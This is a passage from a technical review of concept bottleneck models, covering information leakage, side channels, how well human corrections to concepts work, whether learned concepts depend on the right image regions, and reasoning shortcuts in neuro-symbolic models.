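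They also object to splitting a concept with several options, such as wing colour, into separate yes-or-no questions. On artificial data with four classes of unequal size, a model trained this way often gave two classes probabilities near 1 at the same time. A Minimal CBM can treat all the options as one concept.

### Leakage and accuracy in Minimal CBMs

Almudévar and colleagues deliberately made the concept lists incomplete. On the birds, for example, they kept a random 12 of the 27 attribute groups, and on the animal dataset AwA2 they kept 20 of 85 attributes. On two sets of object images, MPI3D and Shapes3D, the task was to name an object's shape. They withheld the object's horizontal position in MPI3D and the colours of the floor and wall in Shapes3D. They then filtered the images so that the concepts and the withheld factors together determined the shape.

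Leakage here measures how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the withheld factors, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. Each cell in the table gives leakage followed by task accuracy, except in the last column, which gives only the accuracy of a hard autoregressive model.

| Dataset | Ordinary CBM | Minimal, weak penalty | Minimal, medium | Minimal, strong | Autoregressive |
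|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% / 99.9% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0.0% / 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% / 100% | 2.5% / 100% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 0.0% / 30.1% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 73.8% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Birds | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.8% / 77.4% | 2.4% / 73.5% | 75.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% / 91.1% | 1.0% / 90.6% | 0.9% / 90.1% | 0.7% / 88.7% | 89.9% |

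On the object images, the strong penalty removed all the measured leakage but also most of the accuracy. The autoregressive model, which limits information in a different way, scored within a point of the penalized model, so their accuracy is probably close to the best that the listed concepts allow. The ordinary model's near-perfect score therefore depended almost entirely on leaked information.

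The penalty removed much less leakage on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strong version removed about a twentieth of the measured leakage and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. On the birds, leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, but each figure varied by about one percentage point between runs. Concept accuracy on the birds barely changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult on such varied data.

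The measure can also miss leakage. With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, the dimensions contained little about the floor and wall colours, but the model still classified every shape correctly. It probably encoded the shape itself, which was the task label and not one of the withheld factors. In practice, no one has labels for the factors missing from a concept list, so developers cannot use this measure to choose γ. Almudévar and colleagues suggest substitutes that need only the known concepts, such as the oracle impurity score, whose rank correlation with their measure was between 0.66 and 0.90.

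Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. In the ordinary models, correcting several concepts could increase the error. On AwA2, where leakage was already low, all the models behaved almost the same. The weak penalty made corrections on the bird dataset more effective but hardly changed the measured leakage, so part of the benefit may come from the model having seen the replacement values throughout training.

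### Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models

Galliamov and colleagues, whose accuracy comparison appeared earlier, add a different penalty to existing bottleneck models. They penalise all the information that the concept values contain about the image, while rewarding information about the label. For a single dimension, the total is

I(Z*ⱼ*; X) = I(Z*ⱼ*; C*ⱼ*) + I(Z*ⱼ*; X | C*ⱼ*),

which is the information about the concept plus the information beyond it. Minimal CBMs penalise only I(Z*ⱼ*; X | C*ⱼ*). The broader penalty also discourages a dimension from representing its own concept, so the concept loss has to counteract it. And because the objective rewards any information about the label, it can favour keeping leaked information that helps with the task.

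With this penalty, the soft joint model's accuracy on the birds rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, the hard independent model's from 64.4% to 69.1%, and the autoregressive model's from 76.1% to 77.7%. On the varied photographs of aPY, the soft joint model improved from 79.7% to 86.0%. Results on AwA2 were mixed, and the autoregressive model became slightly worse.

Compression may not be the cause of these gains. For the soft joint model, Galliamov and colleagues found that their penalty increased the estimated information about the image. They explain that the ordinary model compresses too much and loses useful features. Changing the strength of the penalty from 0.1 to 0.9 also barely affected accuracy on the birds, which stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%. Unlike the originals, the modified models add noise to the concept values, which may itself improve accuracy on new images. The penalty also raised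 accuracy less than the longer training described earlier, after which the soft joint model reached 79.5% without the penalty and 81.0% with it.

Leakage did fall on the paper's measures. The soft joint model's oracle impurity score on the birds dropped from 4.7 to 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. With half the concepts removed at random, the score dropped only from 13.0 to about 11, so most of the leakage that matters for incomplete concept lists remained. The results for other datasets need checking, because the paper lists identical leakage scores for the unmodified autoregressive model on the birds and on AwA2.

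### f-CBM

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes f-CBM, which uses CLIP's encoders to classify text or text-image pairs. Its loss includes a squared version of the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) that training can minimise. Unlike the original score, this version also penalises a concept value that contains too little information about the label.

The other change is to the label predictor, which uses a Kolmogorov-Arnold layer. Each concept contributes to each class score through a learned curve instead of a single weight. A plot of one curve might show, for example, that "athletic performance" supports the class "sports" up to a certain level, and that higher levels add no further support. This flexibility reduces the need to distort concept values to suit a linear predictor. But the layer still adds up separate contributions, so it cannot express a rule such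 as "exactly one of these two concepts is present".

The table compares f-CBM with a fine-tuned black-box model, using the smaller of two CLIP versions. The last two columns give the CTL of f-CBM and of a label-free bottleneck.

| Dataset | Black-box accuracy | f-CBM accuracy | CTL, f-CBM | CTL, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.6% | 90.6% | 0.005 | 0.212 |
| DBpedia | 100% | 99.2% | 0.003 | 0.383 |
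| N24News | 98.5% | 97.7% | 0.005 | 0.388 |
| Birds, 15 species | 91.3% | 79.3% | 0.026 | 0.063 |

On the text and news datasets, f-CBM nearly matches the black-box model with very little measured leakage. However, N24News is an easy test because the experiment used only four of its 24 categories and 195 concepts that a language model proposed to distinguish them, so leakage may have little to add. On the bird dataset, f-CBM lost 12 points, or 10.5 with the larger CLIP, even though the input included text generated from each bird's attributes. If the attributes follow the usual majority vote, missing concepts are unlikely to explain the loss. A more likely cause is the use of CLIP similarity scores instead of yes-or-no concept labels.

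A low CTL is weak evidence on its own because training directly minimises it, and the model could spread information over several concepts, which CTL does not detect. The interventions on N24News provide better evidence. f-CBM was the only model that kept improving as the researchers replaced more concept values with the reference ones, while one competitor's accuracy fell. In a separate comparison on the same data, adding the leakage term reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy only from 98.18% to 97.97%.

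### Why the reported costs differ

The main reason is completeness, which Havasi and colleagues measure as I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X), a ratio that equals 1 for a complete concept set. Both of their tasks had complete sets, while Almudévar and colleagues withheld concepts on purpose. With a complete set, a model can lose all its leakage and still match a black-box model, so unchanged accuracy does not show whether any leakage remains. When the set is incomplete and leaves some answers undecided, black-box accuracy is a sign that leakage remains.

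The baselines differ as well, even on the birds:

| Method | Species and concepts | Comparison model | With the method | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard autoregressive | 200 species, 112 concepts | 82.7% (best soft model) | 81.7% | – |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 200 species, 12 of 27 groups | 77.6% (ordinary CBM) | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Concepts' Information Bottleneck | 200 species, 112 concepts | 70.8% (soft joint CBM) | 72.7% | 91.9% |
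| f-CBM | 15 species, 112 concepts | 70.2% (best other concept model) | 79.3% | 91.3% |

The Minimal CBM lost accuracy but finished 4 points behind its black-box model, while the models with reported gains finished 12 and 19 points behind theirs. A model can improve on a weak bottleneck model and still be much less accurate than a black box. The black-box models' accuracies range from 77.4% to 91.9%, so differences in pretraining and training can outweigh the effect of removing leakage.

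Alshami and colleagues tested ordinary, autoregressive, stochastic and Minimal CBMs using the same measures. They found that hard models, which have stricter limits, are often less accurate and harder to train. They also found that aiming for higher concept accuracy can reduce leakage, so developers may be able to remove some leakage without a new kind of model.

The amount of leakage researchers find also depends on what they measure. An energy-based model rates how well an image, its concepts and a label fit together. Skirzyński and colleagues report a CTL of 0.0017 for one such model, against 0.0523 for an ordinary CBM. The energy-based model's CTL is so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues examined the representation inside the same type of model and found that it contained 47.1% of the withheld information on Shapes3D,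 against 18.1% for an ordinary CBM. A low leakage score is therefore useful only if the model computes its label from the values that researchers tested for leakage.

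## Can the extra information be left in without harm?

Minimal CBMs remove information that the concept labels do not contain, which lowers accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Other designs deliberately keep this extra information. The named concepts then explain only part of each prediction, but the designs are meant to ensure that people can still correct those concepts.

### Hybrid models and concept embeddings

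A hybrid CBM adds a side channel of unlabelled dimensions to the bottleneck. The label loss trains these dimensions along with the named ones, so they may also come to record a named concept such as wing colour. The label predictor *f* can then ignore the value labelled "dark wings", and correcting that value changes little. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, argued that hybrids respond poorly to corrections for this kind of reason, and proposed a design that gives each concept a vector instead of a single number:

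1. A network turns the image into a representation *h*.
2. For each concept, two small layers compute two vectors from *h*. One, *c*⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, *c*⁻, represents it as absent.
3. A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs the probability *p* that the concept is present.
4. The label predictor receives the mixture *p* *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻ for every concept.

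The user sees only *p*. To correct a concept to "yes", the user sets *p* to 1, and the mixture becomes *c*⁺. Suppose that for one photograph "dark wings" has *c*⁺ = (2, 1), *c*⁻ = (0, 1) and *p* = 0.1. The predictor receives (0.2, 1) before the correction and (2, 1) after it. The correction leaves the second number unchanged, and that number could represent the shape of the beak or anything else in the image. An ordinary bottleneck might encode the beak's shape in whether the concept's score is 0.95 or 0.85, and correcting the score to 1 would erase that information.

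Training a concept embedding model also involves randomly setting each *p* to the true label, a quarter of the time in later experiments. When this happens, the label loss adjusts only the vector for the concept's true state, and *f* learns to handle corrected inputs.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) compared these designs using full concept lists and random subsets that kept a quarter of the bird concepts or a tenth of the animal concepts. The table shows task accuracy without corrections.

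| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter | AwA2, all concepts | AwA2, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary joint bottleneck | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

The ordinary bottleneck lost 11 to 15 points of accuracy when most concepts were missing, while the hybrid and embedding models lost about two points at most. The latter two were also usually more accurate than the black-box model, which learned only from the final labels.

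### The case for benign leakage

Based on results like these, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, and he thinks machine-generated lists are too, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than black-box models. He also cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. If an incomplete list is unavoidable and a large loss of accuracy is unacceptable, some leakage is necessary.

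He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both require splitting each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves unchanged. In a hybrid model, the residual is the side channel, which all the concepts share.

The first condition is sufficiency:

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).

Once the true concepts are known, the residuals must tell the predictor as much about the label as the whole image would. The second is localisation:

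I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −*i* means every concept except *i*. The correctable part of a concept must add as much about the label to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In the example of the four equally common species that differ in wing colour and beak shape, suppose "dark wings" is the only labelled concept. If the side channel records the beak, it supplies the missing bit, so sufficiency holds. The wing value then adds one more bit, just as the true concept would, so localisation holds too. If the side channel records the species, sufficiency still holds but localisation fails, because the wing value adds no information and correcting it may never change the prediction.

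Neither mutual information is easy to compute for a real network. Espinosa Zarlenga's practical proposal is to add a term to the training loss, which is the label loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = average of L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*) with all concepts corrected), *y*).

In an ordinary bottleneck, this is the loss that independent training uses for *f*. In a hybrid, the side channel still comes from the image, so the model learns to combine it with correct concepts. If *f* is flexible enough and corrections leave the residual alone, the lowest possible cross-entropy is

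H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The first term depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second term, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition.

The derivation does not cover localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation occurs because training tends to find simple solutions. When the correct wing colour is already available in a known place, using it is simpler than storing a second copy in the side channel. As evidence, he trained a black-box network with no concept loss on 22 chosen neurons. The extra loss term still overwrote those neurons with true concept values during training. Correcting them afterwards improved the network's accuracy. When not corrected, they predicted the matching concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

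### A hybrid with 22 concepts

His main test used the two bird models with 22 concepts mentioned earlier. The independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, reached 47.6% accuracy. The other model, a hybrid with a side channel of 500 unlabelled dimensions, was trained with the extra loss and reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. After several of its concepts were corrected, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 corrected, which suggests that the side channel was still supplying useful information.

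Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's five were also among the independent model's five. Two independent models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. He concluded that the hybrid uses concepts much as the independent model does, and asked why only the independent model should count as interpretable.

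The loss made corrections much more effective. On the short concept list, a large hybrid, a joint model with logits and a concept embedding model without practice corrections gained nothing from corrections when trained without the loss, but all three improved as more concepts were corrected when it was included. Adding the loss increased training time for a concept embedding model by only about 10%.

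Where the leaked information is stored still matters. A joint bottleneck has no side channel, so the leaked information is stored in the concept values. On AwA2 with nine concepts, adding the loss made joint models more accurate than an independent model before any corrections, but their accuracy fell as corrections overwrote the leaked information.

Comparing individual weights can understate the side channel's influence, because many small weights can together add more to a species' score than a few large ones. If each concept and unlabelled dimension has a value of at most 1, five concepts with weights of 2 can add at most 10 to the score, while 500 unlabelled dimensions with weights of 0.1 can add 50. The hybrid's lead of almost 26 points suggests that the side channel decides a large share of its answers.

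Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any model with an incomplete list of concepts can explain its predictions only in part, so people may as well choose the accurate one. But in a strict bottleneck with hard values, the listed concepts are everything *f* used to choose its answer, even if they are a poor basis for naming the bird. The hybrid's list omits part of what *f* used.

### How a true correction can worsen the answer

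*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correction can still be harmful even when both conditions hold. The paper defines a harmful correction as one that raises the model's average loss on the task.

A small version of their construction uses a made-up bird score that gives 1 point for dark wings and 10 for a hooked beak. "Dark wings" is the only named concept. The side channel records "same" if the predicted wing value and the true beak value are both yes or both no, and "different" otherwise. *f* can compute the beak value from the predicted wing value and this signal.

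One bird has light wings and a hooked beak, so its true score is 10. The encoder wrongly predicts dark wings. The predicted wing value and the beak value are both "yes", so the side channel records "same". The predictor infers a hooked beak and gives a score of 11, which is off by 1.

A birder now corrects the wings to light. This changes only the concept value, so the side channel still records "same". The predictor therefore treats the beak value as "no" too and gives a score of 0. The correction was right, but the error grew from 1 to 10 and the squared error from 1 to 100.

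If the encoder gets the wings wrong 1% of the time, localisation holds exactly in this example, and the side channel falls only 0.08 bits short of the one bit that sufficiency requires. Making encoder errors rarer brings sufficiency arbitrarily close to perfect, while giving the beak more points makes the harm arbitrarily large. Verghese and colleagues proved this as a theorem.

The harm in the theorem comes from larger errors rather than more frequent ones. In the example, the score is wrong for the same 1% of birds before and after the corrections, and the harm can grow without limit only because squared error has no upper bound. Espinosa Zarlenga had also written that no property of the representation alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the label predictor matters too. The theorem states this limit precisely, and it applies even to a predictor that works very well before anyone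 intervenes.

Real models are unlikely to learn this exact code, but a simpler dependence has a similar effect. Suppose the encoder often labels shadowed wings as dark, and the side channel learns to compensate for that error. If someone corrects the wing value, the side channel still compensates, even though the error is gone.

### Penalising harmful steps

The loss with all concepts corrected trains the model for one situation, in which an expert has checked everything. In practice, people check a few concepts and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises each extra correction that makes the answer worse:

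L_mono = average of max(0, loss after correcting one more concept − loss before).

The training procedure samples a random set of corrected concepts and one further concept to correct, and does this five times for each batch of images. The penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictions. Otherwise, training might reduce the penalty by making the concept predictions less accurate.

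They first tested this on artificial data with five known concepts and two to 15 hidden ones, where they could check all 120 orders of correcting the known concepts. Without either loss, 84% of the orders at some point gave worse results than making no corrections. This happened more often when the hidden concepts mattered more to the label. The monotonic loss mainly reduced harm partway through the corrections, and the loss with all concepts corrected mainly reduced harm at the end, so the two worked best together.

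Verghese and colleagues drew 80 lists of 50 concepts from the bird photographs' original 312 attributes. For each list, they trained three hybrids with 32 unlabelled dimensions on top of a frozen CLIP encoder, and tried correcting the concepts in 512 random orders.

| | Neither loss | All-corrected loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy before corrections | 77.94% | 78.21% | 78.11% |
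| Orders that pass through a harmful state | – | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest rise in average loss along the way | – | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |

The first loss removed the harm at the end, where average loss now fell by 0.0019 instead of rising by 0.0198. But nine in ten orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the monotonic loss brought this down to about half, with almost no effect on accuracy.

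These percentages make the problem look larger than it was, because Verghese and colleagues counted any rise in average loss above 0.00000001. A rise of 0.0054 means that the probability of the correct species fell by about 0.5% of its value, on a geometric average. But an average can hide serious harm to a few photographs, which matters more to someone correcting a single diagnosis.

The benefit of corrections was also tiny. With the first loss, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss by only 0.0019. Noisy labels on individual photographs may explain part of this, but the models may also have relied mostly on the side channel. Corrections can't harm a predictor that ignores its concepts, so the monotonic loss could reduce harm partly by making *f* less responsive to them. A low rate of harm is therefore reassuring only if corrections also help.

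### Corrections on unusual images

A side channel can cause larger failures when the images differ from those in training. In their 2025 comparison, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by adding random black and white specks ("salt and pepper" noise) to bird photographs. A person can still recognise the wings in such a photograph and correct the model, so corrections should be especially useful.

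The clearest contrast is between a post-hoc CBM and a version of it with a side channel, using the full list of bird concepts.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Noisy, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 3.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| With a side channel | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Before any concepts were corrected, the noise made both models almost useless. Correcting every concept fully restored the accuracy of the model without a side channel, because each correction replaces a damaged value with a constant, so *f* receives nothing from the noisy image. The model with a side channel still received damaged information through it and was right only half the time. Its accuracy under noise varied by about 10 points between runs, much less than the gap between the two models. This failure is called leakage poisoning,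 and it also affects concept embedding models, because both vectors for each concept are computed from the image.

In defending leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts such safety concerns as legitimate but sets them aside, arguing that shortcut learning, for example, is a weakness of neural networks in general. Leakage poisoning is harder to set aside this way, because full correction removed the effect of the noise when the model had no side channel.

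The proposed remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept two constant vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and adds an image-dependent residual to each:

vector = constant + (1 − H(*p*)) × residual,

where H(*p*) is the entropy of the predicted concept in bits. At *p* = 0.5 the entropy is 1, so the residual disappears. At *p* = 0.9, about 53% of it remains. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on noisy images, so the model automatically relies less on the leaked information there. Training also drops residuals at random and includes a loss computed from the constant vectors and the true concepts alone, so the model learns to manage without any leakage.

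On AwA2 with a tenth of the concepts, MixCEM's accuracy was 98.0% on clean images and 83.7% on noisy ones when every concept was corrected. On noisy images, it beat a concept embedding model by up to about 48%. Before any correction, MixCEM was still sensitive to noise. With a quarter of the bird concepts, both models exceeded 74% accuracy on clean photographs, but with specks on 5% of the pixels, MixCEM fell to 29.7% and the concept embedding model to 24.1%.

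The mechanism depends on the encoder being uncertain when an image is unusual. If the encoder is confidently wrong, most of the residual gets through. The researchers also note that an expert cannot correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable, so some of the poisoning may remain.

### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Good responses to corrections show that a model uses its concepts, but not that it uses nothing else. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, make this point and propose a direct test. They run the model twice on each image, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by something that doesn't depend on the image, such as its distribution over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which the two answers agree:

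SIS = average of 1[normal answer = answer without the image's side channel].

The score is the percentage of test images on which the side channel did not change the answer, so a score of 60% means that it changed 40% of the answers. With 1,000 test images, the measured score is within about 4.3 points of the true one at 95% confidence, according to the inequality that Debot and Marra use, although they give a margin of 2 points.

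The tests covered several designs, including concept embedding models, and used two tasks, one with celebrity photographs and one that required adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores. Those with flexible label predictors scored low even on the addition task, where the digits determine the sum and the side channel was unnecessary. Ordinary training does not favor using the concepts when another route predicts the label equally well.

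Debot and Marra therefore add a penalty on the difference between the two runs. With this penalty, flexible models could reach high accuracy on the addition task while barely using the side channel. Models with simpler, more readable predictors lost accuracy when they relied less on it. The side channel can supply combinations of concepts that a weighted sum cannot express, so it may be compensating for a simple predictor rather than a missing concept.

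On the celebrity photographs, this reliance may add little accuracy. A model with a linear predictor was 84.94% accurate at predicting whether a person looks young without the penalty, and 84.75% accurate with it. Many of the model's largest weights belonged to unnamed dimensions without the penalty, whereas with it the largest weights belonged to concepts such as "grey hair" and the model responded better to corrections.

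The SIS does not detect extra information in the concept values themselves. If the value for "grey hair" also carries information about wrinkles, removing the side channel leaves that information in place, and the SIS can still be 100%.

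## Do the learned concepts mean what their names say?

An encoder may predict the colour of a bird's tail from the colour of its head. If the two colours usually match, the value for "black tail" can agree with its label and show no leakage, as with the crow whose wings the encoder never used. Leakage concerns the information a concept value passes to the label predictor, so a test for it doesn't show which part of the image the value depends on.

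In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found signs of both problems in the models of Koh and colleagues. They tested for leakage by training x-ray models with only one concept each. For one of the ten concepts, predicting the arthritis grade from the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80, but predicting it from the joint model's value gave an error of only 0.44, so the joint model's value must have carried extra information. Independent training removed this advantage, giving an error of 0.79, but it did not fix the other problem, which they studied on the bird photographs.

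### Which part of the image does a concept depend on?

Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a concept's value. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, gradually turns a noise image *x*′ into the photograph *x* and adds up how strongly the value responds to each pixel along the way. The contribution of pixel *i* to concept *j* is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*g*ⱼ(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*.

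For "wing pattern", the saliency maps highlighted the whole bird in both the joint and the independent model. For "leg colour", three saliency methods all missed the leg. Both models had predicted these concepts correctly on the photographs shown.

This evidence is suggestive at best. It comes from a few pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept bottlenecks. A network may also need to see the body to find the wing, so a map that covers the whole bird does not prove that the network ignored the wing. The missing leg is harder to explain this way.

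Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the same idea by altering the images. They defined a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines its value. Changes outside this region should not affect that value.

The first experiments used simple drawings in which each position holds either a triangle or a square. The shapes at different positions are independent, so using the wrong position doesn't help the network predict a concept. Every network reached perfect concept accuracy. For each concept, an algorithm then searched for the change outside the local region that most changed the predicted probability. The average shift, out of a maximum of 1, was at least 0.4 in every network and above 0.9 in those with seven layers. Depth affected the shift more than the number of weights did. Neither weight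 decay nor training on adversarially altered images brought the shift below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

These are worst cases, and the search may produce images unlike any real photograph. Raman and colleagues therefore also blacked out parts of ordinary images. The table shows the average change in a concept's predicted probability when they hid its own region or that of an unrelated concept.

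| Model and images | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, drawings | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free bottleneck, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The network in the first row did well on this test, even though the search algorithm could shift its predictions by the maximum amount. Sensitivity to contrived changes therefore does not show that a model normally relies on the wrong region.

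The bird results are more worrying, because hiding an unrelated body part changed the predictions almost as much as hiding the relevant one. Both changes were small, which is expected because most attributes are absent from most birds and hiding a tail gives no reason to revise "red tail: no". But that does not explain why they were so similar. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models infer tail colour from the head or body. The masks are imperfect, because the dataset marks only the centre of each body part and a large wing may extend beyond the hidden area. Black patches are also unusual in photographs, though filling them with an average value gave similar results.

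### When one attribute stands in for another

An encoder can predict a concept accurately without looking at it if other concepts reveal it. Raman and colleagues give a bound on the error of such a predictor. Suppose it knows *s* other attributes perfectly. Each of them occurs with probability at least β, and when it occurs, it predicts the missing concept with an error of at most α. The total error is then at most

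α + (1 − β)^*s*.

If ten attributes each occur in 30% of birds and each predicts the tail colour with 95% accuracy, a model using them would have an error of at most 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%. The 0.7¹⁰ is the chance that a bird has none of the ten, assuming the attributes are independent, which bird attributes are not. The example still shows how a model could predict tail colour with about 92% accuracy without using the tail.

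More varied training data help. In another test, Raman and colleagues compared images that share a concept's true value but differ in other ways, and recorded the largest difference between their predicted values for that concept. When the training data included half of the available combinations of concepts, this difference fell to 0.06 on the drawings and 0.14 on the birds and everyday scenes.

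As with the cows and mountains, more data of the same kind cannot separate two concepts that always occur together. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) uses handwritten digits in which each digit always has its own colour. The labels for "is a 2" and for the colour of the 2s are then identical, so an encoder could use either shape or colour to predict both. Chest x-rays are a less extreme example. Patients with lung lesions are often on support devices, so an encoder might learn to recognise the device and report a lesion.

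Similarity between concept vectors is an unreliable guide to which concepts a model treats as interchangeable. On the coloured digits, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik checked whether each digit's vector was most similar to that of its colour, and vice versa. In concept embedding models, this was not the case for 13% of the concepts on average, with large differences between runs. On the bird photographs, the concepts that a model represented similarly also changed from one training run to the next.

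### Reasoning shortcuts

Some models are trained without concept labels. Neuro-symbolic models often combine a neural network, which predicts the concepts, with a fixed logical rule that computes the label from them. Researchers hope that the network can satisfy the rule only by learning the right concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, studied cases where this is false. They call a model a reasoning shortcut if it fits the training labels as well as any model can but its concepts differ from the true ones.

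Suppose each example contains two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label indicates whether the digits differ. The same network classifies each image separately, and a fixed rule compares the results.

| True digits | Label | Correct reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | same | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | different | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | different | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | same | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

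A network that swaps 0 and 1 throughout gets every label right. More examples would not expose the mistake, because the table already covers every case. If the network treats all images of a digit alike, the only other wrong readings are everything as 0 and everything as 1, and both give wrong labels whenever the digits differ. Labelling a single image as "0" rules out the swap and leaves only the correct reading.

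Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, contrast this task with one in which the label is the sum of the digits. The sum task needs no concept labels, because a sum of 0 is possible only if the network reads both digits as 0. Their general condition for networks that read each image separately is that two copies of one digit must never have the same label as two copies of another. The sum task meets this condition because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, but the comparison task fails it because both pairs are labeled "same".

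The network's design also matters, because a network that processes both images together can learn either of two acceptable readings in each of the four cases. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 ways to get every label right, 15 of which misread the digits in at least one case. Labelling one digit in one case settles only that case and leaves eight possibilities. Ruling out every shortcut requires labelling a digit in each of the four cases.

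The 2023 study by Marconato and colleagues found such shortcuts in practice. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model to tell whether three binary values contain an odd number of ones, using every possible combination as training data. For each kind, they collected 30 runs that fit the labels almost perfectly, and all 90 models had learned a shortcut. When they made the models process each value separately, none learned one. If one shared reader handles all three values, swapping 0 and 1 in every position turns an odd count into an even one, so the swap produces wrong labels, unlike in the two-digit case.

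*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which let a model swap two concepts without breaking any rule. For example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A model that reports pedestrians as red lights will still stop correctly, but its explanation will be wrong. If someone reuses these concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for a pedestrian.

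Marconato and colleagues tested a neuro-symbolic model on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. When trained without concept labels, the model had an F1 score of 71.4% for the car's actions but only 39.4% for the concepts. Training on concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% and lowered the action score to 68.2%. Shortcuts do not explain all of the remaining error, since a network trained only to predict the concepts scored 60.3%. Some of the annotations were poor, especially those needed to decide on a left turn.

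### When do labels fix the meaning?

With a fixed rule, the final labels are enough if every combination of concepts has its own label. For two yes-or-no concepts, the label 2*C*₁ + *C*₂ meets this condition because each of the four combinations gives a different value. The label "*C*₁ or *C*₂" does not, since three combinations give "yes".

Concept labels are enough to make the learned concepts match their names if the labels cover every concept and every possible combination of concepts, and the model fits them all. The proof assumes that the true concepts can be recovered from each image, and it considers only models whose predictions depend solely on those concepts and not on, say, the background. Few datasets come close to covering every combination. After the majority vote, the bird dataset contains at most 200 of the 2¹¹² (about 5 × 10³³) possible combinations of its 112 attributes.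 An encoder could therefore match every training label while using the bird's head to predict the attributes of its tail. The guarantees described earlier that need only a few labels avoid this problem by assuming that another method has already separated the factors.

Networks that process objects separately need fewer combinations, because what they learn about a digit in one image applies to every other image. Separate processing is harder to arrange for the parts of a bird or a knee, which appear together in one image.

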